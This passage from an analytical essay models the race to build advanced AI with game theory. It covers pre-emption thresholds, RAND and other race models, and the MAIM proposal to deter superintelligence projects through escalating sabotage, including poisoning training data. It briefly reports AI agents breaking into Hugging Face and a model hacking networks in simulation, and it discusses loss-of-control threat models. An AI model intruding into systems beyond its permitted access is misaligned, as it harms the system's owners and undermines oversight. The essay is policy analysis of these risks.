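This makes *D* affect the decision again, but as a reason to hurry. Suppose a player puts its own chance of alignment at 80% and its rival's at 75%. With *D* = 100, its pre-emption threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If it puts the rival's chance at 70%, the threshold falls to zero. With *D* = 1,000, a difference of one percentage point is enough to reduce the threshold to zero. The players who most fear a catastrophe and least trust their rivals have the strongest reason to go first. Häggström's history of AI companies founded out of distrust for earlier ones fits this pattern well.

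The premium can also be negative if a player realises that its own rushed system has only a 70% chance of being aligned while a more careful rival's has 80%. With *D* = 100, its threshold would be about 28.6 instead of 14.3. So *D* cancels completely only if the two systems are equally dangerous, and it deters a player who realises it is the more careless one.

### What waiting means in a nuclear standoff

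Tan applies the same method to a state that is considering a nuclear first strike. Here *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *V* is the value of victory, and *D* is the damage from retaliation. If the state waits, peace continues and its payoff is zero. Striking is worthwhile only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

This time *D* stays in the formula. If the enemy has a reliable second strike, *π* is tiny, so the threshold is very high. With *π* = 1%, *D* = 100 and *I* = 10, victory would have to be worth 10,900.

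The formula is identical to the AI survival threshold when *S* is 0, and with the numbers in the table it gives the same 37.5 and 262.5. Acting first has the same payoff in both cases, so the contrast comes entirely from waiting, which brings peace for the nuclear state but the rival's deployment for the AI developer. Tan openly assumes this difference rather than deriving it from the technologies, describing the AI opponent's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred".

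If the AI rival would also wait, waiting yields zero, so the pre-emption threshold rises to the survival threshold. In that case, *D* deters AI developers as it deters nuclear states.

The reverse also works. Suppose a nuclear state is certain that its enemy is about to attack and that the attack would cost it *D*. Striking first is now worthwhile if

*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* > −*D*

which simplifies to *V* > *I*/*π* − *D*. A larger *D* makes a first strike *more* attractive. With *D* = 100 and *π* = 0.8, the state should attack even if victory is worth nothing. Thomas Schelling described this danger during the Cold War as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

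A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, illustrates the nuclear case with simple payoffs. Each side gets 0 if neither strikes and −4 if both do. If only one strikes, it gets −2 because of retaliation, and the other gets −5. A state therefore does better to refrain unless it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above two-thirds. Both sides prefer mutual restraint, but neither wants to be the only one to refrain. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others.

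The post assumes that a first strike would destroy some of the enemy's weapons. If second-strike forces were perfectly safe, a state would gain nothing by striking first, so it would refrain whatever it expected the enemy to do. Real forces are never perfectly safe, but missile submarines come close enough that nuclear powers can hold back without trusting one another. AI developers have no equivalent, so their restraint depends much more on what they expect their rivals to do. This difference is narrower than the one Tan draws, but it still favours the pessimistic argument.

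### How sure a developer has to be that its rival will deploy

Let *w* be the chance that the rival will deploy an equally risky system if this player waits. Tan sets *w* at 100%. For any other value, with *S* = 0, the threshold for going first becomes

(*I* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Using the same numbers as before:

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway (*w*) | Threshold if *D* = 100 | Threshold if *D* = 1,000 |
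|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 99% | 12.75 | 15 |
| 90% | 15 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 137.5 |
| 0% | 37.5 | 262.5 |

The catastrophe's size matters in every row except the top one. If *D* is 1,000, even a 10% chance that the rival would hold back triples the threshold. Someone who takes extinction seriously should therefore be very sensitive to small doubts about whether the rival will deploy.

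Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, challenge the assumption. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and add that each side can influence what the other does. If a government announces a race, its rival has a reason to raise its own estimate of *w*. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, which would mean that *S* is well above zero. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, similarly call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is in both sides' interest.

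Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments quoted in the forum post, gives the best reply. Safety advocates themselves hold that nobody can build a superintelligence and leave it unused like a warhead. A state that holds back would therefore have no way to retaliate if its rival secretly built one and aligned it well. Ash concludes that mutual restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is well above 50%.

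The post answers that the required probability depends on the stakes. If the other side will pause, building alone is a bad bet once the chance of doom exceeds *W* / (*W* + *D*), where *W* is the benefit of winning and *D* is the harm of doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, the bottom of Dario Amodei's range. This is Tan's survival threshold without the cost of deployment. The arithmetic is right, but Ash's point about secrecy is a reason to think *w* is high, and lowering the required probability of doom doesn't answer that point.

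Tan accepts that better information could help for a while. A leader who could verify that its rival was years away from deployment would have no reason to hurry. But as the finish came closer, the player behind might see that it was about to lose and rush out an unsafe system.

A rival's restraint also has to last. If the rival would wait only six weeks and then deploy the same system, *w* is still close to 100%. The delay helps only if the rival uses it to make the system safer, or if both sides use it to reach a longer agreement.

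### The RAND model: when mutual restraint is stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the think tank RAND, models two countries that decide at the start, and at the same time, whether to race. Each can keep to a baseline pace or accelerate and give less attention to risk. One of them will build general AI first and receive *A*, and the other will receive a smaller benefit, *B*. At equal speeds, each has a 50% chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either country accelerates, each loses the same amount, *c*, because of the added danger.

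Suppose that *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 25%. One country's expected payoffs are:

| What the countries do | *c* = 10 | *c* = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| This country accelerates alone | 70 | 40 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 30 | 0 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

When *c* is 10, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and get 50 instead of 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player follows its own interest and both end up worse off than if they had held back. When *c* is 40, a country that breaks mutual restraint alone gets 40 instead of 60, so neither gains by doing so and restraint is stable.

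A country that accelerates while the other doesn't expects to gain (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 20 here, before counting the danger. Cooperation becomes possible once the shared risk exceeds this gain, which seems to contradict Tan.

But in both columns, a country whose rival accelerates gains exactly 20 by accelerating too. The cost *c* cancels, just as *D* does in Tan's model. Mutual acceleration is therefore also stable, even when *c* is huge. Tan replies to Abraham and colleagues that their game describes the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan's describes a race already under way. That is a fair account of the difference, since Abraham and colleagues leave open what the rival will do and Tan assumes it will accelerate. But that assumption isn't evidence that a race can't stop once it has started.

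The RAND payoffs also imply that a country does better by keeping to the baseline if the chance that its rival will do the same is above 20/*c*. This threshold is 50% when *c* is 40 and 10% when *c* is 200. A larger shared danger cannot remove the fear of being left behind, but it makes countries willing to rely on a rival's restraint even when that restraint is less likely.

In a second version, the countries choose a lasting strategy and earn something each year until general AI arrives. Mutual restraint can then hold even when *c* is only 10, provided that caution brings better yearly returns than accelerating alone. The difference must be more than 1.1 if general AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, and more than 10 if the chance is 50%. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as general AI gets closer, which agrees with Tan's worry about a final sprint. The commercial record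 gives little reason to expect better returns from caution, since Google and Anthropic earned less than OpenAI by waiting in 2022.

Abraham and colleagues stress that countries need a way to verify each other's conduct, because in every version of their game a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. They also assume that both countries assess the danger alike, which is generous given that estimates from within the AI industry range from almost nothing to near certainty. If one government thinks *c* is 10 and the other thinks it is 40, only the more worried one is willing to hold back, and it may expect the other to cheat.

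### Races in which developers choose how careful to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an earlier model that has influenced much of this work. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

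A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how capable any team is, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. With *µ* = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| High enmity (*e* = 1) | 50% | 80% |
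| Moderate enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 60% |

More information can increase the danger. If two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead. This result is in tension with the RAND authors' hopes for verification, but the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once and have no agreement to check, so they can use information only to compete.

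A worse disaster does deter teams from cutting corners in this model, although the 2013 paper doesn't present it that way. Enmity, *e*, is the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and disaster. If winning is worth 100, losing 0 and disaster −100, *e* is 0.5, and five teams run a 60% risk of disaster. If disaster is worth −1,000, *e* falls to about 0.09, and all five choose full safety, because a team that cuts corners and wins creates a danger that a more careful winner would have avoided. In Tan's basic model, by contrast, both players' systems are equally dangerous, so one player's caution doesn't reduce the danger.

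In the newest model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change their development speed as they go. Each firm's profits grow with its own capabilities and shrink with its rival's. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm can develop at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

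Suppose that a year of development at full speed raises a firm's profits by about 10%, that the same progress by its rival lowers them by about 6%, and that safety advances at half of full speed. Suppose too that the yearly risk of disaster is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give three cases:

- Below 2% a year, both firms race, and a lasting joint slowdown cannot hold.
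- Between 2% and 5%, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above 5%, racing forever is no longer stable. A firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never will.

The last result shows that a shared catastrophe can deter, because the danger depends on the most advanced system. If the leader slows down, the danger falls for everyone until the follower catches up. The leader gives up part of its lead but gets some safe years, even without cooperation. The firms in this model care only about lost profits. If they also counted the deaths, they would slow down at lower levels of risk.

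These figures are illustrative, and the real ones may be less favourable. Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over ten years, is about 1–3% a year, a range that straddles the lower cutoff. If profits respond five times as strongly to capabilities, the cutoffs rise to 10% and 25%, and firms with Amodei's beliefs would race. Between the cutoffs, the slowdown also collapses if a firm can hide its internal progress long enough to build a lasting lead before its rival responds.

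Fudenberg and Koh's model resembles the present AI race better than Tan's does, because companies release one AI system after another and can change speed between releases. Tan's model fits a final contest in which two players are ready at the same moment and a single deployment determines the outcome. Nobody knows whether the AI race will ever reach that point. If it does, the earlier stages may affect how many players are ready and how much they trust one another.

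### Changing the payoffs through liability or sharing

Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. One is a penalty that only the leader pays. In Tan's equations, the leader loses an extra sum, *D*_private, if its system is misaligned. The follower doesn't pay it, so it doesn't cancel. With *S* = 0, the pre-emption threshold becomes

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*_private) / *π*

This equals the social threshold when *D*_private is 2*D*. In the example with *D* = 100, a penalty of 200 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5. At that point the leader and the follower each expect to lose 20, so neither gains by going first. A smaller penalty of 50 doubles the threshold from 12.5 to 25.

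The full penalty of 2*D* is so large partly because, in the equation, the leader pays it only if the system is misaligned, which has a 20% chance here. Under the rule in Tan's text, the leader always forfeits its collateral for an uncertified release, so a penalty of only 2(1 − *π*)*D* reaches the social threshold. That is 40 instead of 200 when *D* is 100, and 400 instead of 2,000 when *D* is 1,000.

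The other remedy is to share the prize, which raises *S*. The pre-emption threshold reaches the social threshold when the follower's share is

*S** = (1 − *π*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*)

This share is 0.4 when *D* is 100 and about 0.49 when *D* is 1,000. In the first case, the winner keeps 60% of the benefits, and the pre-emption, survival and social thresholds are all 62.5. A share of only 25% moves the suicide region from 12.5–37.5 to 25–50 but doesn't narrow it.

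If the players split the benefits equally, neither ever wants to lead, because the follower receives the same benefits without paying for deployment. Tan regards erring toward caution in this way as a useful buffer against underestimating the danger. But an equal split could also leave a safe and valuable system unused while each player waits for the other to pay for it, unless they share the costs too. And a state that expects the winner to dominate the world has little reason to believe a promise that the winner will later share the benefits.

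### Whether a warning disaster would slow the race

Tan doubts the common hope that a limited AI disaster would frighten the competitors into cooperating, much as Chernobyl changed attitudes to nuclear power. Tan's examples include a trading program that sets off a financial crash, a control system that cuts power to hospitals, and terrorists who use AI to make a new pathogen. Such an event might convince both players that *D* is larger than they thought, but this wouldn't slow them down, because *D* cancels out of their decision. Players who think their own systems are safer would even speed up, because a larger *D* increases the saviour premium. Tan expects a disaster to bring restraint only if it leads governments to impose liability or prize-sharing.

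This conclusion is too strong, even within Tan's model. A disaster would also teach people that alignment is harder than they had believed, which lowers *π*. If *π* falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the pre-emption threshold rises from 12.5 to 20, because there is less reason to rush to deploy a system that is less likely to work. The suicide region also grows, and players who still race can expect even worse outcomes.

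A developer's response also depends on whose system caused the disaster. If a rival's system did, the developer may conclude that the rival is careless and that it must win the race itself. If its own system did, it has less reason to think itself safer than its rival, and its saviour premium shrinks or turns negative.

A disaster could also change *w*. If *D* is 1,000 and each side comes to see a 10% chance that the other will now hold back, the threshold triples. A public disaster is well suited to changing both sides' expectations because each knows that the other has seen it. Abraham and colleagues also mention that minor accidents could cause a public backlash that stalls development and makes acceleration less useful.

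Tan finds support in 2024 and 2025, when the race between the United States and China accelerated while researchers were warning about extinction. But a warning is much easier to dismiss than a disaster. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, although no rival had agreed to stop. That counts against the strict version of Tan's claim, but the pause was short and didn't spread to the rest of the industry.

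Experimental evidence gives Tan's pessimism some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers for a race of uncertain length. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which advanced them one step, and unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

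Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. The opponent's previous move mattered more. In one analysis of 338 players, those who were level in the race and had just played safe had about 80% higher odds of choosing unsafe development if their opponent had just chosen it. Players who were behind also took more risks than those who were ahead.

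The experiment tests Tan's claim imperfectly because the risk was private, whereas Tan's catastrophe hits everybody. The volunteers also played for small stakes, and the researchers examined the opponent's behaviour only after their planned comparisons had found nothing. If the pattern holds for companies and governments, it weakens the case for liability as well as for warnings, since raising a private penalty that is already high may change little. It also suggests that a warning disaster would slow the race mainly by changing what competitors see one another do. One company's visible pause might then achieve more than a higher estimate of the damage, if its rivals noticed the pause before they pulled ahead.

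## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: a proposal to add retaliation

A state that waits in an AI race has no second strike to punish a rival that goes ahead, but it may be able to wreck the rival's project before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states use this threat to restrain one another, and calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, when the paper was published.

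Such a threat would make waiting safer. In Tan's model, a state that expected sabotage to stop its rival half the time would have far less reason to deploy first than one certain that its rival will deploy.

### Who threatens whom, and over what

Rival powers, above all the United States and China, tolerate each other's ordinary AI work but threaten to disrupt any project that could produce superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay by the same three people, describes a scenario in which China is close to building AI that improves itself, and discusses how the United States might respond.

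Two fears could provoke an attack. One is that a state might gain a monopoly on superintelligence and use it to dominate the others, perhaps by inventing weapons that defeat their nuclear forces. The other is that developers might lose control of a superintelligence, which would endanger every country. The clearest trigger is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation designs the next.

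The response would start small and grow if the project continued:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the project, for example by tampering with training data so that the finished system performs badly.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling or the power plants that supply it.
4. The attacker destroys data centres physically, for instance with missiles.
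5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They want governments to make the order of these steps clear to one another, build data centres far from cities, and leave consumer-facing AI services alone. They present MAIM as both a description of how great powers will behave anyway and a policy worth strengthening.

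### Striking before the system works

Nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that has happened, while MAIM tries to stop an AI system that doesn't work yet. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, accepts this difference. It likens MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and argues that critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. This is a good reply on one point. The victim of a nuclear strike has to know who attacked in order to retaliate, but the prospect of sabotage can discourage a developer who would never learn who was responsible.

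Relying on a first strike also makes MAIM less stable. A nuclear power with submarines at sea can wait when a warning is doubtful, because it can still retaliate after an attack. A state that waits on a doubtful warning about superintelligence may lose its only chance to act, so it has a reason to strike early on the basis of a forecast. If the forecast is wrong, it will have attacked a project that was no threat.

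| | Nuclear second strike | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act that the threat deters | A nuclear attack | A bid for superintelligence that one state would control, or that nobody could |
| Can the other side see it? | Satellites and radar detect missile launches | Large data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |
| Threshold | A launch or an explosion | Fully automated AI research, which grows out of ordinary research |
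| Time to respond | Minutes, or longer if submarines survive | Probably months, but possibly days or weeks |
| Credibility | Fairly high, because the victim has already suffered an attack | Doubtful, because the saboteur attacks a nuclear power first |
| Can the target protect itself? | Hardly at all against a large attack | Partly, by hiding, spreading out or reinforcing its projects |

The threats also differ in how much a state loses by defying them. Nuclear retaliation is deterrence by punishment, which leaves attackers worse off than if they had done nothing. Sabotage is mainly deterrence by denial, which makes the project fail. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state loses about as much by abandoning its project as by having a rival sabotage it, so it might as well try.

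If superintelligence would be worth 100 to a state and an attempt to build it costs 10, the attempt is worthwhile unless sabotage works more than 90% of the time. If superintelligence would be worth 1,000, sabotage has to work more than 99% of the time. If other states also punish a failed attempt by imposing a further loss of 100, the 90% threshold in the first case falls to 45%.

In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis concludes that sabotage alone probably can't guarantee that a rival's AI project fails. A strong enough threat would therefore have to include attacks on things other than AI, which would turn a limited form of deterrence into a much more dangerous one.

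Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a rival. The rival has to spend money and effort on protection, which slows its research, and it reveals how determined it is by ignoring milder attacks. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but it is a much smaller claim than the name suggests, since mutual assured destruction would have failed if it had only delayed a nuclear war.

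### Hidden and scattered projects

For now, the leading AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that these projects need hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

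These weaknesses may not last. Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips steadily reduce the need for very large data centres, so sabotage can slow AI development but is unlikely to stop it permanently.

Cyberattacks might not achieve much either. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to the MIRI essay. Abecassis has seen American and Chinese teams sabotage each other in tabletop exercises about superintelligence, which slowed both sides but never stopped either.

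AI models that can break into well-protected networks, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in a simulation, would make sabotage easier, but they can also find and repair flaws. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that if AI helps defenders enough to block cyberattacks and covert sabotage, a state that wanted to stop its rival would have only missiles left.

A state able to destroy an AI project would still have to know which one to target. Satellite pictures of a data centre can't show whether the AI running inside is answering customers' questions or developing more advanced AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this the central objection to MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out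 its threat.

Espionage could break the circle, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies would readily spy on AI companies. But stolen documents contain only what the developers know, and developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do.

### A threshold that companies approach gradually

A state that launches a nuclear missile crosses the line in one unmistakable act, whereas AI companies approach fully automated research in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem, because no single step seems worth a war.

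Even the companies find it hard to tell whether a model has crossed the line. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that could take over its research, and it was less sure that Mythos Preview fell below that threshold than it had been with any earlier model. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make the same judgement with less information, and a mistake could lead to a bombing.

Critics and defenders of the proposal also disagree about how much time rivals would have to respond. Abecassis thinks automated research could produce a decisive advantage before anyone detected it and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja say that under most projections a rival would have months or years, long enough to move through several of the steps. Abecassis would avoid the problem by drawing the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or building very large data centres. These activities are far easier to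 observe, but restricting them would also prevent many harmless uses of AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Russia doesn't know exactly what would cause NATO to shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew NATO never would.

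Vague threats can deter, but in both examples the other side can stay safe by not doing something unusual. An AI company that wants to stay clear of the MAIM line would have to stop its normal business at some point, and if the line is vague, the company can't know when.

### Whether sabotage would lead to nuclear war

Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 review of American nuclear policy, which left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite this threat in MAIM's favour, but it is also one of the best arguments against MAIM. If the threat protects the power grid, it may also protect the data centres connected to the grid. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of starting a nuclear war by sabotaging those data centres.

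Delaney lists six actions that China might take against American AI, in rising order of severity: cyberattacks, untraceable sabotage, frequent assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, small nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and high-altitude nuclear explosions to destroy electronics across the United States. Either of the last two would be the first nuclear attack since 1945. Delaney thinks they are much less likely than cyberattacks, but they show that a plan modeled on nuclear deterrence could lead to the use of nuclear weapons.

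The main reply is that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that, without agreed steps, a frightened state might go straight to war, and that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, would be the most likely to. Starting with milder attacks at least gives both sides time to negotiate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether a race or a deterrence regime carries the greater nuclear risk, and it's hard to see what evidence would settle the question.

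Iran's nuclear programme, the comparison that Hendrycks and Khoja prefer, is not very reassuring. Iran suffered years of spying and sabotage, then American and Israeli air strikes in 2025, and a wider war in 2026. The milder steps were not enough to avert the harsher ones. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

Delaney puts numbers on the whole argument:

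| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | About 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If both are true, the United States backs down | About 60% |

Together, the three probabilities give about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But by Delaney's own definitions, the first two claims are enough for that delay, and their combined probability is 42%. The 25% figure is better read as the chance that China attacks and the United States then gives way. All three probabilities are personal judgements, but if they are roughly right, sabotage is considerably more likely to happen than to work as MAIM's proponents intend.

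### Governments that doubt the danger

MAIM works only if each government believes that superintelligence is possible and dangerous, and that the other believes this too. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government with those doubts would neither sabotage a rival nor expect to be sabotaged. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum repeat a warning from nuclear history that someone always fails to get the message.

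Most governments also regard training an AI model as legitimate business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as security officials learn more, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But by the time governments adopted it, they had seen the effects of atomic bombs on two cities and in many tests. They have seen no comparable disaster caused by superintelligence, and MAIM is supposed to prevent one.

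### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Physical attacks on data centres, the fourth of MAIM's steps, have now happened in war. The day after the United States and Israel began their 2026 attack on Iran, Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. More than six months later, sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, reports that some customer data is permanently lost. By August the two sides had hit at least five data centres, including one belonging to a bank in Tehran, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美伊战事新变化* (2026). Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, also describes attacks in Russia and Ukraine.

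These strikes support Hendrycks and Khoja on one point, since cheap drones did lasting damage to very expensive buildings. They are little evidence of whether a state would attack to prevent superintelligence. Iran justified its strikes by saying that Amazon provided cloud services to American military intelligence, and CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes a strategy of answering military strength with economic pain. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for giving the buildings a military use. Iran was also already at war with the United States, and a Chinese attack on a data centre in Texas in peacetime would be a far bigger step.

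Amazon told its customers to move their data to other regions, which illustrates how a large company can keep operating after losing a site. The effect on new investment may be greater. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a huge complex in Abu Dhabi, but by September it had not signed a lease, according to MSN. The delay may have other causes, but if fear of drones contributed, the threat of attack changed where an AI company was willing to build but did not stop it from building.

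### Reassuring a rival instead

A state that doesn't fear its rival's superintelligence has less reason to sabotage it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could reduce that fear. In the worst case, which they call "trampling", a country uses an overwhelming AI advantage to threaten another's survival. A government that expected trampling might start a preventive war, even at the risk of a nuclear one.

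The United States could publicly promise not to trample anyone, so that breaking the promise would damage its reputation. It could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how its AI systems behave, or take steps that would make trampling very difficult.

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. AI might make the United States so powerful that it no longer cared about its reputation or about penalties that seem large today. Its leaders might also change, or their aims might change once domination became possible. Hendrycks and Khoja think such obstacles are decisive, writing that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest answer that a rival only has to be confident enough to prefer peace, not certain.

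Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that an overwhelming AI advantage is possible, a 50% chance that, if it is, the United States would get it first, and a 50% chance that the United States would then trample China. The chance of all three is 12.5%. If American promises reduce the last figure to 20%, the combined chance falls to 5%. That might be enough to prevent a war, even though China would still have serious doubts about American intentions.

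Such reassurance addresses only one of the two fears behind MAIM, because an American government could sincerely respect China's sovereignty and still lose control of its own AI system.

RAND researchers have made similar proposals. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring AI-fuelled conflict and making the systems around AI more resilient, without disrupting American progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. These proposals are closer than MAIM to Cold War practice, in which nuclear powers tolerated one another's arsenals and deterred their use. For the same reason, they would do little to stop a developer from deploying an unsafe system.

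Public support for MAIM has come from advocates. The Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm quotes an appeal to policymakers to "put this strategy into action", but that doesn't make MAIM government policy. A government might already be practising the covert steps, but a threat can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it.

### Whether the threat would reach a company

MAIM threatens states that seek dominance, but companies make most decisions to deploy AI. A single release of a profitable chatbot somewhat better than the last one is not a bid for world domination, and Hendrycks and colleagues want saboteurs to leave consumer services alone, so the threat adds almost nothing to *c*, the loss in the deployment inequality that the company expects if things go wrong. MAIM would therefore not have changed OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT, or Google's and Anthropic's decisions to follow.

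The threat is more relevant to what companies do internally. A company that hands its research over to AI systems has already deployed them in Carlsmith's sense. Customers, courts and regulators may not notice, but a foreign intelligence agency might. MAIM could therefore, in principle, help deter internal deployment, which liability and the market do very little to discourage.

Even so, the cost might be too small to deter a company. Suppose one expects automated research to earn it $50 billion, and sabotage would cost it $100 billion in equipment and lost sales. It would go ahead unless the chance of sabotage was above 50%. It might also expect its government to defend it or pay for some of the damage.

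A foreign threat would therefore probably have to work through the company's own government, which might order the company to stop. Abecassis warns that a government could instead let its companies continue for fear of losing the race. Delaney treats the United States as a single decision-maker for simplicity but acknowledges that independent companies make many of the choices.

Foreign governments may not draw the distinction either. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers' reactions to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, which found that they treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A company seeking only profit could therefore provoke an attack without intending to, and a threat it hadn't noticed would not have restrained it.

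Hendrycks and colleagues count loss of control as a reason for sabotage, so a rival might in theory attack a project merely because it was unsafe. But the danger would have to be very large to justify the risk of war. Suppose a government thinks that a foreign project has a 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and that attacking it has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war. An attack that was sure to remove the danger would make sense only if the catastrophe would be at least two and a half times as bad as the war. If the attack only delayed the project and halved the danger, the catastrophe would have to be at least five times as bad.

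Extinction could meet that test, but the government would need great confidence in a 2% estimate about a system it had never examined. If its own companies were running similar risks, it would also invite the same treatment. Some kinds of sabotage would even add to the danger. Stealing a rival's model narrows the rival's lead, but if the model is misaligned, two countries then have it.

A government that feared only an accident would have less drastic options than sabotage. It could tell its rival what was wrong with the system or share its own safety research, since neither side wants an accident. Sabotage makes more sense when the rival's project looks likely to succeed, because the government would then gain little by warning the developers.

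## Agreements to wait: treaties, verification and shared gains

Sabotage makes going ahead with a dangerous AI project less attractive. An agreement could instead make waiting more attractive, because a developer that holds back loses much less if its rivals hold back too. But deployment is profitable, so developers need a reason to keep a promise to wait. Countries have made such a promise worth keeping at least once, even though it restricted a profitable product.

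### How giving up CFCs came to pay

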